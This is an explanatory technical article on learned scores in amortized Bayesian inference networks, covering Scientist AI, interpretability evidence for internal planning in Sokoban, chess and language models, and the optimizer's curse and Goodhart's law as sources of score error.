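# Learned scores for ranking hypotheses, and how they depart from the true posterior

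## Posterior inference, amortization and internal search

Bayesian inference calculates how probable different hypotheses are given some data. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, then raises the probability of those that predicted the data well and lowers the probability of those that predicted it badly. This calculation is easy for two hypotheses but infeasible for the number that a serious problem involves, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the answer. Such an inference network takes a question and some data, and outputs either a probability or a sample from the distribution over hypotheses that the full calculation would have given.

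How a large network of this kind would reach its answer is mostly unknown. It might generate a few candidate explanations, score them with a quick measure of plausibility, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Training would have shaped this measure, which may not match the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, the network could keep an explanation only because its score is too high.

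### Prior, likelihood and posterior weight

Take a hypothesis *h*, meaning one possible explanation of the data *D*. Its prior, P(*h*), is the probability it had before the data came in. Its likelihood, P(*D* | *h*), is the probability that *h* gives to the data that did come in. The product of the two is the posterior weight of *h*. Bayes' rule turns weights into posterior probabilities by dividing each one by the sum of them all:

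P(*h* | *D*) = P(*h*) · P(*D* | *h*) / Σ P(*h′*) · P(*D* | *h′*)

The sum runs over every hypothesis *h′* under consideration. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, or the normalizing constant, since dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One way to set the prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is to write each hypothesis in a fixed language and give it a prior of 2 to the minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so simpler hypotheses get higher priors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, adopt a prior of this kind for the AI system described later. They acknowledge that how to choose the language is an important question.

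Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B. A takes 4 bits to describe and gives the data a probability of 0.02, while B takes 10 bits and gives the data a probability of 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.02 | 0.00125 | 0.72 |
| B | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 0.00049 | 0.28 |

The data are 25 times more likely under B than under A, but A's prior probability is 64 times higher, so A's posterior probability is about 2.6 times B's. A second, independent observation with the same two likelihoods would reverse the ranking and raise B's posterior probability to 0.91.

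The less probable hypothesis still affects the prediction. Suppose the chance that a certain drug is toxic is 1% under hypothesis A and 90% under hypothesis B. The Bayesian posterior predictive averages these two chances, weighted by the posterior probability of each hypothesis, and comes to about 26%. Using only the leading hypothesis, A, would give 1%.

The normalizing sum has one term for each hypothesis. If every string of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of plain text) describes a hypothesis, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years. Unstated possibilities make the sum harder still, as Bengio and colleagues illustrate with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but computing the probability of rain given wet grass requires adding up all the other weather that could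 have wet it, as well as causes nobody mentioned, such as a sprinkler. Even a single likelihood can require a large sum, because a theory that covers only part of the world gives the data a definite probability only after a sum over everything the theory leaves open. It can therefore be infeasible to compute even one posterior weight.

### Sampling and amortization

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods are the classical way to avoid computing the normalizing sum. They move from hypothesis to hypothesis so that, in the long run, the share of steps spent on each one equals its posterior probability. In the best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a move and then accepts or rejects it by comparing the weights of the current and proposed hypotheses. The weights enter only as a ratio, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) points out, so the normalizing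 sum cancels.

In the example, with proposals equally likely in both directions, a move from B to A is always accepted, and a move from A to B is accepted with probability 0.00049/0.00125, or 0.39. In the long run, the chain spends 72% of its steps on A. The algorithm doesn't need to sum the weights, but it does have to evaluate the true weight of every proposal. MCMC also has to start again for each new dataset, and it can be very slow when the probable hypotheses are far apart, because a chain at one peak of the distribution may take a long time to reach another.

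Amortized inference does the heavy computation in advance, training a network that then needs little computation to answer each new query. The term comes from accounting, where it means writing off the initial cost of an asset over time, and *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) applies it to the computation spent on training. Typically, developers draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, and adjust the network so that, given those data, it assigns more probability to the hypothesis that produced them. They repeat this for many simulated pairs. The loss they minimize amounts to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true posterior and the network's version of it, averaged over datasets. This requires only a simulator, so developers never have to compute a posterior weight.

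The time saved by amortization varies a good deal. In a test reported in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), training took about 12 hours, after which the network needed about 4 seconds per dataset, compared with about 35 minutes for a standard sampler. Amortization therefore took less total time from around the twenty-first dataset. The saving per input was much smaller in a toy problem from *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies amortized inference to graphs. Training took 38 minutes, after which the network needed just under a second per graph, compared with about four seconds for MCMC, which processed 500 test graphs in 33 minutes. At those speeds, amortization would take less total time only after several hundred graphs.

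Each of those networks works for one family of models. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, train a single network that takes the data and a description of the prior and likelihood, and returns an approximate posterior for whatever model is described.

MCMC checks the true weight at every step and, given long enough, converges on the right distribution even if its proposals are poor. With amortization, a trained network answers faster but makes no such check when it runs, so its answer is only as good as the mapping it learned. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) therefore limits its claim of quick inference to new data from the same source as the training data or a closely related one. If the true posterior weights can be computed, Ko and Domke offer importance sampling as an optional correction, which draws hypotheses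 from the network's answer and reweights them by those weights.

### Where a learned score could enter

Some methods fall between the two, searching explicitly but using a network to rank hypotheses. *GenSBI* (2026) describes one such method, neural ratio estimation. A classifier learns to distinguish whether a hypothesis is paired with data it generated or with data from another hypothesis. Its output yields an estimate of the posterior density at any candidate in a single pass. Drawing samples still requires an MCMC run, but the chain compares values from the classifier instead of true weights.

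The classifier's output is a learned score, a quantity shaped by training that a search uses to rank its candidates. The score error of a candidate is its learned score minus its true log posterior weight, ignoring any constant that all candidates for the query share. In base 2, the log weights in the example are −9.6 for A and −11 for B. Scores of −3.6 for A and −5 for B would be perfect, because both are 6 too high and a shared constant is ignored. Scores of −9.6 for A and −9 for B have an error of 2 bits on B, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Converted into probabilities, these scores put B at 0.61 and raise the estimated chance that the drug is toxic from 26% to 55%.

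Running the search for longer does not fix such an error. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) places neural updates inside an MCMC chain without correcting them afterward. Its results agreed closely with those of standard samplers, but errors in the learned updates can bias the posterior, and longer chains do not remove the bias. The paper suggests restoring a Metropolis–Hastings step that uses a separately trained reference posterior for comparison, which helps to the extent that the reference is right.

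Metropolis–Hastings still reaches the correct distribution when a noisy estimate replaces the weight, provided the estimate is never negative and is right on average. A trained score usually fails that condition because it returns the same wrong value every time the same candidate comes up, so the error doesn't average out.

All these searches run in ordinary code outside the network, where an engineer can log every candidate and every score. Internal search is the same sort of process inside the network: computation that produces several candidates, evaluates them and keeps some. All three parts have to be there. A network that maps data straight to an answer does not search in this sense, however accurate it is. Ko and Domke's network, for instance, encodes the model description, merges the pieces and decodes them into a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and nothing in that design calls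 for separate candidates. (Whether a network that does search counts as an optimizer with a goal of its own is a further dispute.)

A network might search internally because its computation is limited. It cannot store an answer to every query it has to handle, and no network of practical size can sum over 10³⁰ hypotheses. Where a few hypotheses hold most of the posterior mass, generating a few plausible candidates and weighing only those would be a decent approximation. But weighing them properly requires their likelihoods, which may also contain intractable sums. For the same computation, a score that is quick to compute and roughly right on common queries could therefore reduce the loss more than an exact calculation on fewer candidates. Training might find such a method, but it might equally find a direct mapping or a set of heuristics that uses no candidates.

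The posterior weight, the learned score and the training loss are different quantities. The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior weight of a hypothesis given a dataset, whether or not anyone has built a network. The learned score is also for a hypothesis given a dataset, but the network's parameters determine it, and it exists only while the network is running. The training loss is a single number for the whole network, averaged over the training distribution, which is the distribution of queries and data that the developers trained on. The network has no access to this loss at run time, so an internal search could not use it to rank candidates.

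Training lowers the loss, which depends on a learned score only through the network's final outputs. The average loss can therefore be low even if scores are badly wrong on some queries. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.61 when the true value is 0.28. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its excess loss on that query, meaning the expected loss above the lowest achievable value, is about 0.22 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If such queries make up one in ten thousand of the training distribution, they add about 0.00002 to the average, which would be hard to notice. A score may also be badly wrong while the output is right, because later layers compensate for the error.

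### Scientist AI

The question became pressing with Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, for a highly capable AI that has no goals and only estimates what is true. The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior weight. An inference machine, a neural network trained largely on synthetic examples from the world model, answers questions by approximating the average of those theories' predictions. Since a single pass through a network gives a quick and fallible answer, the design adds run-time deliberation, in which the system uses extra computation to refine the estimate with explanations, arguments and proofs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the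 part that assigns probabilities the Predictor. They pair it with an Explainer, a learned model that proposes a few unobserved statements relevant to the query. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are, and the system averages over several such sets. The proposal's central claim is that the true posterior is the only optimum of its training objective.

Parts of this design explicitly use learned scores. The Explainer's statements get their probabilities from the Predictor, which is itself an approximation. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also expect the inference machine to estimate the likelihoods that go into the posterior over theories, which gives theories that require a lot of computation likelihoods that are too low. They consider this bias mostly reasonable, and the reason a system with limited computation would use chemistry rather than the equations of quantum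 physics for large molecules. It is still a score error, with a predictable direction. The 2026 safety argument excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation, which probably include ordinary score errors.

The Predictor might also search within a single pass, ranking candidates without writing them out as statements, but this is a hypothesis. No one has yet shown an inference network that does so, and in the 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues discuss an optimizer hidden in the Predictor's weights only as a possible objection. There is also no finished system to examine. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI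 in check?*. For now, the evidence that networks learn to search internally comes from networks trained for other purposes and applies to inference networks by analogy.

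## Learned scores found inside trained networks

Some networks trained without a search algorithm have learned to search internally and rank candidates by a learned score. The clearest case is a small network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Chess networks and language models show parts of the same process.

An internal search needs ways to propose candidates, score them, prune the bad ones and stop. Reading an answer from a network's activations (the numbers its units output as it runs) is not enough to show that the network has these parts. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its activations may well reveal many future numbers, but the task needs no planning (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change the activations and check whether the output changes too.

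### Planning in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied networks with a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. These networks have three layers, which run three times per move and carry their state over to the next move. They learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which favours choices that earn more reward but doesn't provide a model of the game or a search procedure.

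Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next leave it, if at all, and another predicted which side the player would next enter it from. Both probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

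To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They used the directions the probes had learned to alter the activations, marking the short route as unused and pointing the first step along the long one. In the third layer, this made the network take the long route in 98.8% of levels where the routes were for the player and 80.6% where they were for a box. Random directions of similar size had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. The box intervention worked less often in the first layer, in 56.2% of levels.

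*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network builds its plans. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them, the path channels, hold the plan. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

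The network builds routes from both ends at once. It first activates a few squares next to each box and each target. Learned weights between neighbouring squares then extend these fragments one square at a time until they meet. Signals from walls, boxes and targets reduce the activations at those squares, which stops a route from extending too far.

Pruning uses the same weights. When a route hits a wall, the wall's negative activation spreads back along the route and weakens it until an alternative can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative activations positive in plans that were about to collapse. For channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, this prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases. The figure was lower for short-term channels, at 48.9%, perhaps because negative activations have other uses there. In one level, the altered network planned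 a route through a wall.

The network chooses between the remaining routes by competition. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each direction's channel suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon shuts the other off. With the connections between the two channels removed, both routes stayed active.

The activation along a route therefore works as a learned score. Taufeeque and colleagues liken it to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the total reward to expect after taking a given action. Unlike a Q function, though, the activations do not reflect a route's length. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should score lower. The network usually takes the shorter route only because routes grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first. To separate the effect of length from that of connecting first, the researchers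 started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer one, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network took the shorter one.

Here the true expected reward corresponds to the true posterior weight in inference, and the score departs from it in a way that rarely shows on ordinary levels. Another error appears on larger boards. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, and its activations fade as a route gets longer, so those for a correct but very long route can die out before the route connects. On one family of zig-zag levels, the network failed on every board larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain its state by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25×25. Larger multipliers could make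 the plan unstable, with activations stuck in a loop.

Extra computation also helped, as expected of a search. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, and the plans they read from it grew more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% gain in levels solved when the network processes the opening board ten times before it moves. The network makes a fixed number of passes per move, but it often pauses for a few moves before acting, and its plan changes faster during those pauses.

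Bush and colleagues give only qualitative evidence that the network evaluates its plans, namely examples in which a poor route gives way to a better one. Taufeeque and colleagues make the case much stronger by tracing the pruning and competition between plans, and they found the same competitive structure in four more networks trained from different random starts. But they cannot explain every choice, because moving the player one square sometimes changes which plan wins for no apparent reason.

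### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine runs an explicit tree search, but they examined only its policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. Leela's developers trained this network to match the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the policy network solves and a weaker version does not.

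The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations of the square where the piece would land. They took activations from a slightly altered position and substituted them one square at a time. In the middle layers, the substitution had the largest effect at the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, substituting that square's activations lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most influential of 61 other squares was 0.55. A probe could also predict the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

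One part of the network seems to carry this information back to the present choice. Setting to zero a single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. (Attention weights control how much information passes from one square to another.)

Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along one line of play. They note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would make it a search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

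A network can evaluate moves well internally and still choose a bad one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have picked after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favour safe play, and 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. Steering the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 that the network had missed and lost 129 that it had solved.

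Sandmann and colleagues also judged the network's preferences against independent standards. On each puzzle, they ran the search that generates training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The training objective would therefore have favoured that move, but such positions had probably never come up in training. The network's value head, a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position, rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles. A preference for safety that is sensible in most games seems to have carried over to rare positions where it is wrong. On puzzles that the network already solves, by contrast, the final layer makes the engine's search more efficient.

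### Candidates inside language models

Language models sometimes consider more than one candidate for a word before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features (patterns of activation with a recognizable meaning) for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model began a line leading to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they did not measure how the model ranks the candidates.

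Smaller open models plan ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. Only models with 14 billion parameters or more reliably wrote "an" where "accountant" required it, and switching off the features for the planned word worsened their performance. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

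*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break in many models, and more so in larger ones, but that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) took small models and replaced all their activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. Given the trend with size, today's largest models may well plan more than any of these.

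Multiple-choice questions are a simpler case because the prompt supplies the candidates. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that models first select a winner by its content, then attach it to a letter. A November 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a possible mechanism, in which parts of the model retrieve whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. A LessWrong post titled *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* disputes that account.

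Some evidence suggests that language models also have a more general internal estimate of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, and identified the 1% of units in a layer that the probe relied on most. Setting those units to zero cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing random units left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the chosen units hardly changed factual recall. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may just be ones with unusually large activations. Even if the estimate is real, it predicts whether the model will succeed and does not rank rival answers.

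### Measuring the error of an internal score

To measure score error inside an inference network, researchers would want a problem small enough that they could compute every posterior weight exactly. After training a network on it, they would first check that some layer represents several hypotheses at once, since otherwise there would be nothing to rank.

Researchers could look for the score with a probe, but the result depends on what the probe is trained to predict. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that language models hold without expressing them, trains a probe to predict whether a candidate answer is correct and treats its output as an internal score. This suits a search for hidden knowledge, but it could mislead a study of score error. A probe trained to predict correctness extracts the best estimate it can find, which may be better than the score the network uses to rank hypotheses.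 Training the probe to predict which hypotheses the network keeps would be safer.

The resulting score would be in arbitrary units. Researchers could convert it to bits by comparing it with true log weights on familiar queries, although this would hide any error in the score's overall scale on those queries. Suppose one unit equals three bits, and the network scores the earlier hypotheses A and B at 0.3 and 0.5. B then leads by 0.6 bits. By the true weights A should lead by 1.4 bits, so the score puts B 2 bits too high relative to A. Researchers could repeat the comparison on queries from outside the training distribution to see whether the errors are larger there, and whether they favour one kind of hypothesis.

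The last step is to lower B's score by those 2 bits and see whether B's reported probability falls from 0.61 to the correct 0.28, and whether random changes of the same size have little effect. If it doesn't fall, the probe has probably found something that only correlates with the score. In the Sokoban network, for example, changing the player's planned path through a probe altered the next move as intended in 20.7% of trials, compared with 53.2% when the path was changed through the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified directly. The check matters most off distribution, where the probe may stop working. It could also reveal an accurate score that later layers override, as in the chess puzzles.

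It is unknown whether this procedure would find a score in an inference network. The Sokoban networks learned from reward, and the language models learned mainly to predict text. The chess network's training is the closest match, because the network learned to reproduce a probability distribution, but that distribution came from a search for winning moves.

The tasks also differ. A player can push a box only one way at a time, so the Sokoban network loses nothing by suppressing all but the strongest route. An inference network that suppressed B would put the chance that the drug is toxic at 1% instead of 26%, which would add about 0.63 nats to its loss. Training would discourage this, though it would less strongly discourage a search that kept several high-scoring hypotheses and dropped the rest. The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can produce an internal score with systematic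 errors, but it does not show that training a network to estimate a posterior does so.

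## Why choosing the top-scored candidate selects for error

A search that keeps the candidate with the highest learned score tends to keep one whose score is too high, even if the scores are right on average. Taking the maximum favours candidates whose scores are overestimates as well as candidates that are probable. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman recalls that he and his co-authors published an overlapping analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

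### The optimizer's curse

A candidate's score is *s* = *v* + *e*, where *v* is its true log posterior weight and *e* is the score error. We assume the errors are unbiased, so that *e* averages zero over many different queries for any candidate chosen before seeing the scores. The queries must differ because rerunning the same query would give the same error.

Let *c* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the one with the highest true weight. Then:

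*s*(*c*) ≥ *s*(*b*), because the search chose *c*

*v*(*c*) ≤ *v*(*b*), because *b* is the best candidate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *e*(*c*) ≥ *e*(*b*), so on every query the chosen candidate's error is at least as large as the best candidate's. The true weights alone determine which candidate is *b*, so *e*(*b*) averages zero, and *e*(*c*) averages zero or more. The average of *e*(*c*) is above zero unless the search always finds the best candidate.

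The effect is largest when the candidates are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. For *N* candidates, the chance that every error lies below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error does. The averages in the table follow from this formula.

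| Candidates | Average excess of the top score | Overstatement of the posterior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.7 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 26 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 130 times |

The last column treats the scores as natural logarithms of posterior weights, with noise of 1 nat (about 1.4 bits). With 100 candidates, the search typically overstates the top candidate's weight about twelvefold. If all 100 are equally probable, each has a true probability of 1%, but converting the scores into probabilities would give the top one roughly 7%, and discarding the other 99 would raise that to 100%. Sampling candidates in proportion to their scores, a remedy discussed later, selects for error less strongly than taking the maximum.

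The excess is smaller when one alternative is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, give figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between values is one standard deviation of the noise, the search picks the best alternative 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54. When the gap is two standard deviations, it picks the best 92% of the time and the average excess is 0.21. The original paper reported excesses of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.

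The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, *N*. Biau (2026) explains in *The Random Analyst*, a study of researchers who try many analyses and report the highest estimate, that the excess approaches √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations for very large *N*. Squaring the number of candidates therefore multiplies the excess by only about one and a half.

Correlated errors also reduce the effective number of candidates. Suppose the errors of any two of 100 candidates have a correlation of 0.75. Three quarters of the error variance is common to all the candidates and does not affect their ranking. The remaining quarter has half the standard deviation, so the excess halves to 1.25, about what six independent candidates would produce. An internal search that proposes many variants of one explanation might therefore select for less error than its number of candidates suggests.

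Repeating the search may not reveal the overestimate. In one of Biau's examples, with 2,981 independent candidates, the reported maximum averages 3.5 standard errors too high but varies only a third as much as a single estimate. Two independent searches would almost never pick the same candidate, yet their maximums would be similar. By analogy, two separately trained networks could give their best explanations similar scores that are both too high.

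Evaluating the winner again on independent data removes the bias, because the new errors had no part in the selection. Running the same network again would not help, but calculating the true weight would. A second score with unrelated errors would also help, as long as the search didn't then use that score to choose among many winners.

### When selection adds no bias

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts a prior on the true values, models how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the alternatives by their posterior means. Here, the prior on true values describes how the log weights of proposed candidates are distributed, and is separate from the prior P(*h*) that goes into each weight.

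The remedy works because choosing a winner adds no information beyond what the scorer already has about the query. Let *I* be that information, and let each candidate's score be E[*v* | *I*], its expected true value given *I*. The scores depend only on *I*, and the search chooses by comparing them, so the winner's expected true value is exactly its score, however many candidates there were.

If the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normal with variance σ², the corrected estimate is the posterior mean, which equals the raw estimate divided by 1 + σ². *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) applies this standard formula to the problem. When the prior and noise variances are equal, the correction halves the estimate. Among 100 candidates, the highest raw estimate then averages 3.5 and that candidate's true value averages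 1.8, so the halved estimate is right on average.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search still picks the same candidate. That candidate may well not be the best one, since the highest true value among the 100 averages 2.5. The correction only removes the overestimate of its value. If the noise differs between candidates, the correction can also change the ranking. For example, a candidate with a raw score of 3 and a noise variance of 1 has a corrected score of 1.5, while one with a raw score of 2.5 and a noise variance of 0.25 has a corrected score of 2 and so ranks higher.

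The correction also depends on whether the network needs weights or log weights. Probabilities come from the weights. The log of an expected weight is higher than the expected log weight, by a quarter of a nat when the variances are equal, so a score could be unbiased on one scale and biased on the other.

The condition that the score use all the available information also matters. Lu and Deng discuss the statistician Philip Dawid's claim that selection has no effect on Bayesian inference, because a posterior takes account of all the data. They agree, but show that selection can still bias an estimate that uses only the winner's own result. In one example, ten treatments have true values with a correlation of 0.5, and the noise variance is four times the prior variance. If the best result is 3.25, an estimate based on that result alone divides it by 5 to give 0.65. Accounting for its being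 the highest of ten related results lowers the estimate to 0.40. A network that scored each hypothesis without considering the others' scores could make the same mistake.

Selection before the data reach the scorer can also cause errors. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) considers a statistician who estimates a success rate but sees only experiments with at least two successes. The usual posterior is still correct if each experiment has its own success rate, drawn afresh from the prior, but if they all share one rate, the statistician has to account for the missing experiments. A scorer that receives only candidates or data that passed an earlier filter could have the same problem.

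The assumed variances also have to be right. If the standard deviation of the true values is half what was assumed, their variance is a quarter of the assumed value, and the correction should divide by 5 instead of 2. A raw score of 3 should then become 0.6, but halving gives 1.5. A network could learn the right correction on the training distribution and apply it to unfamiliar queries where it is too weak.

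An inference network trained to give accurate probabilities might learn all these corrections, because uncorrected scores would raise its loss. Training would then correct for the optimizer's curse even if no one had planned for it. The later dispute over Scientist AI is about whether training produces such a score, and for which queries.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting among existing options is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures require an intervention that changes the options, and adversarial failures require another agent.

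Regressional Goodhart is the plain form of the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. A quick plausibility score that is right on average but noisy would fail this way. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the gap between measure and goal unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Both are right, because the Bayesian correction removes the overstatement but the search still misses some of the best candidates.

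Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates for which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen when the measure omits something that hardly mattered among ordinary candidates. Suppose the hypotheses in a network's training data were all about equally long, so the network learned to score them by their fit to the data, regardless of length. A wider search might reach a hypothesis that lists every observation. It fits perfectly, but if it is 200 bits longer than its rivals, its prior is lower by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, which the score does not reflect.

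A change in how the data arise can have the same result. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design speed. In a severe storm, a score trained on ordinary weather would then favour hypotheses with too little wind. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the change can be sudden and can't be seen in typical outputs. A Bayesian correction fitted to ordinary candidates would be too small in the storm example.

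Causal Goodhart could apply to a search that edits its candidates to raise their scores, but not to one that only ranks fixed hypotheses, since choosing a hypothesis has no effect on whether it is true. Suppose detailed hypotheses in the training data were often right because experts had written them. Adding invented details would then raise a candidate's score without adding any expertise, and each extra claim can only make the hypothesis less probable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

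Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals who exploits the measure. In the earlier drug example, a manufacturer that knew how the network scored hypotheses could publish papers written to make the safe hypothesis score highly. A part of the network trained to propose high-scoring candidates could put similar pressure on the score without any outsider. But an adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires another agent, and it is debatable whether that part would count as one.

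### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether a wider search still finds better candidates depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. The normal distribution has a light tail, so very large errors are extremely rare. With a heavy tail, the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size increases, so very large errors still occur occasionally.

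Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a candidate scores 10. It could be an average candidate with a true value of 0 and an error of 10, or an excellent one with a true value of 3 and an error of 7. If the errors are also normal with standard deviation 1, the excellent candidate is about a billion times more likely, because an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 7. If instead the probability density of a large error falls with the cube of its size, an error of 7 is only about 3 times as likely as an error of 10. A true value of 0 is still 90 times as likely as a true value of 3, so the average candidate is about 30 times more likely.

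Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the score as the true value plus an independent error, and study the expected true value when the score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, this expectation rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the expectation falls back to the average over all candidates. The top-scored candidate in an extremely wide search is then no better, on average, than a random pick, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart.

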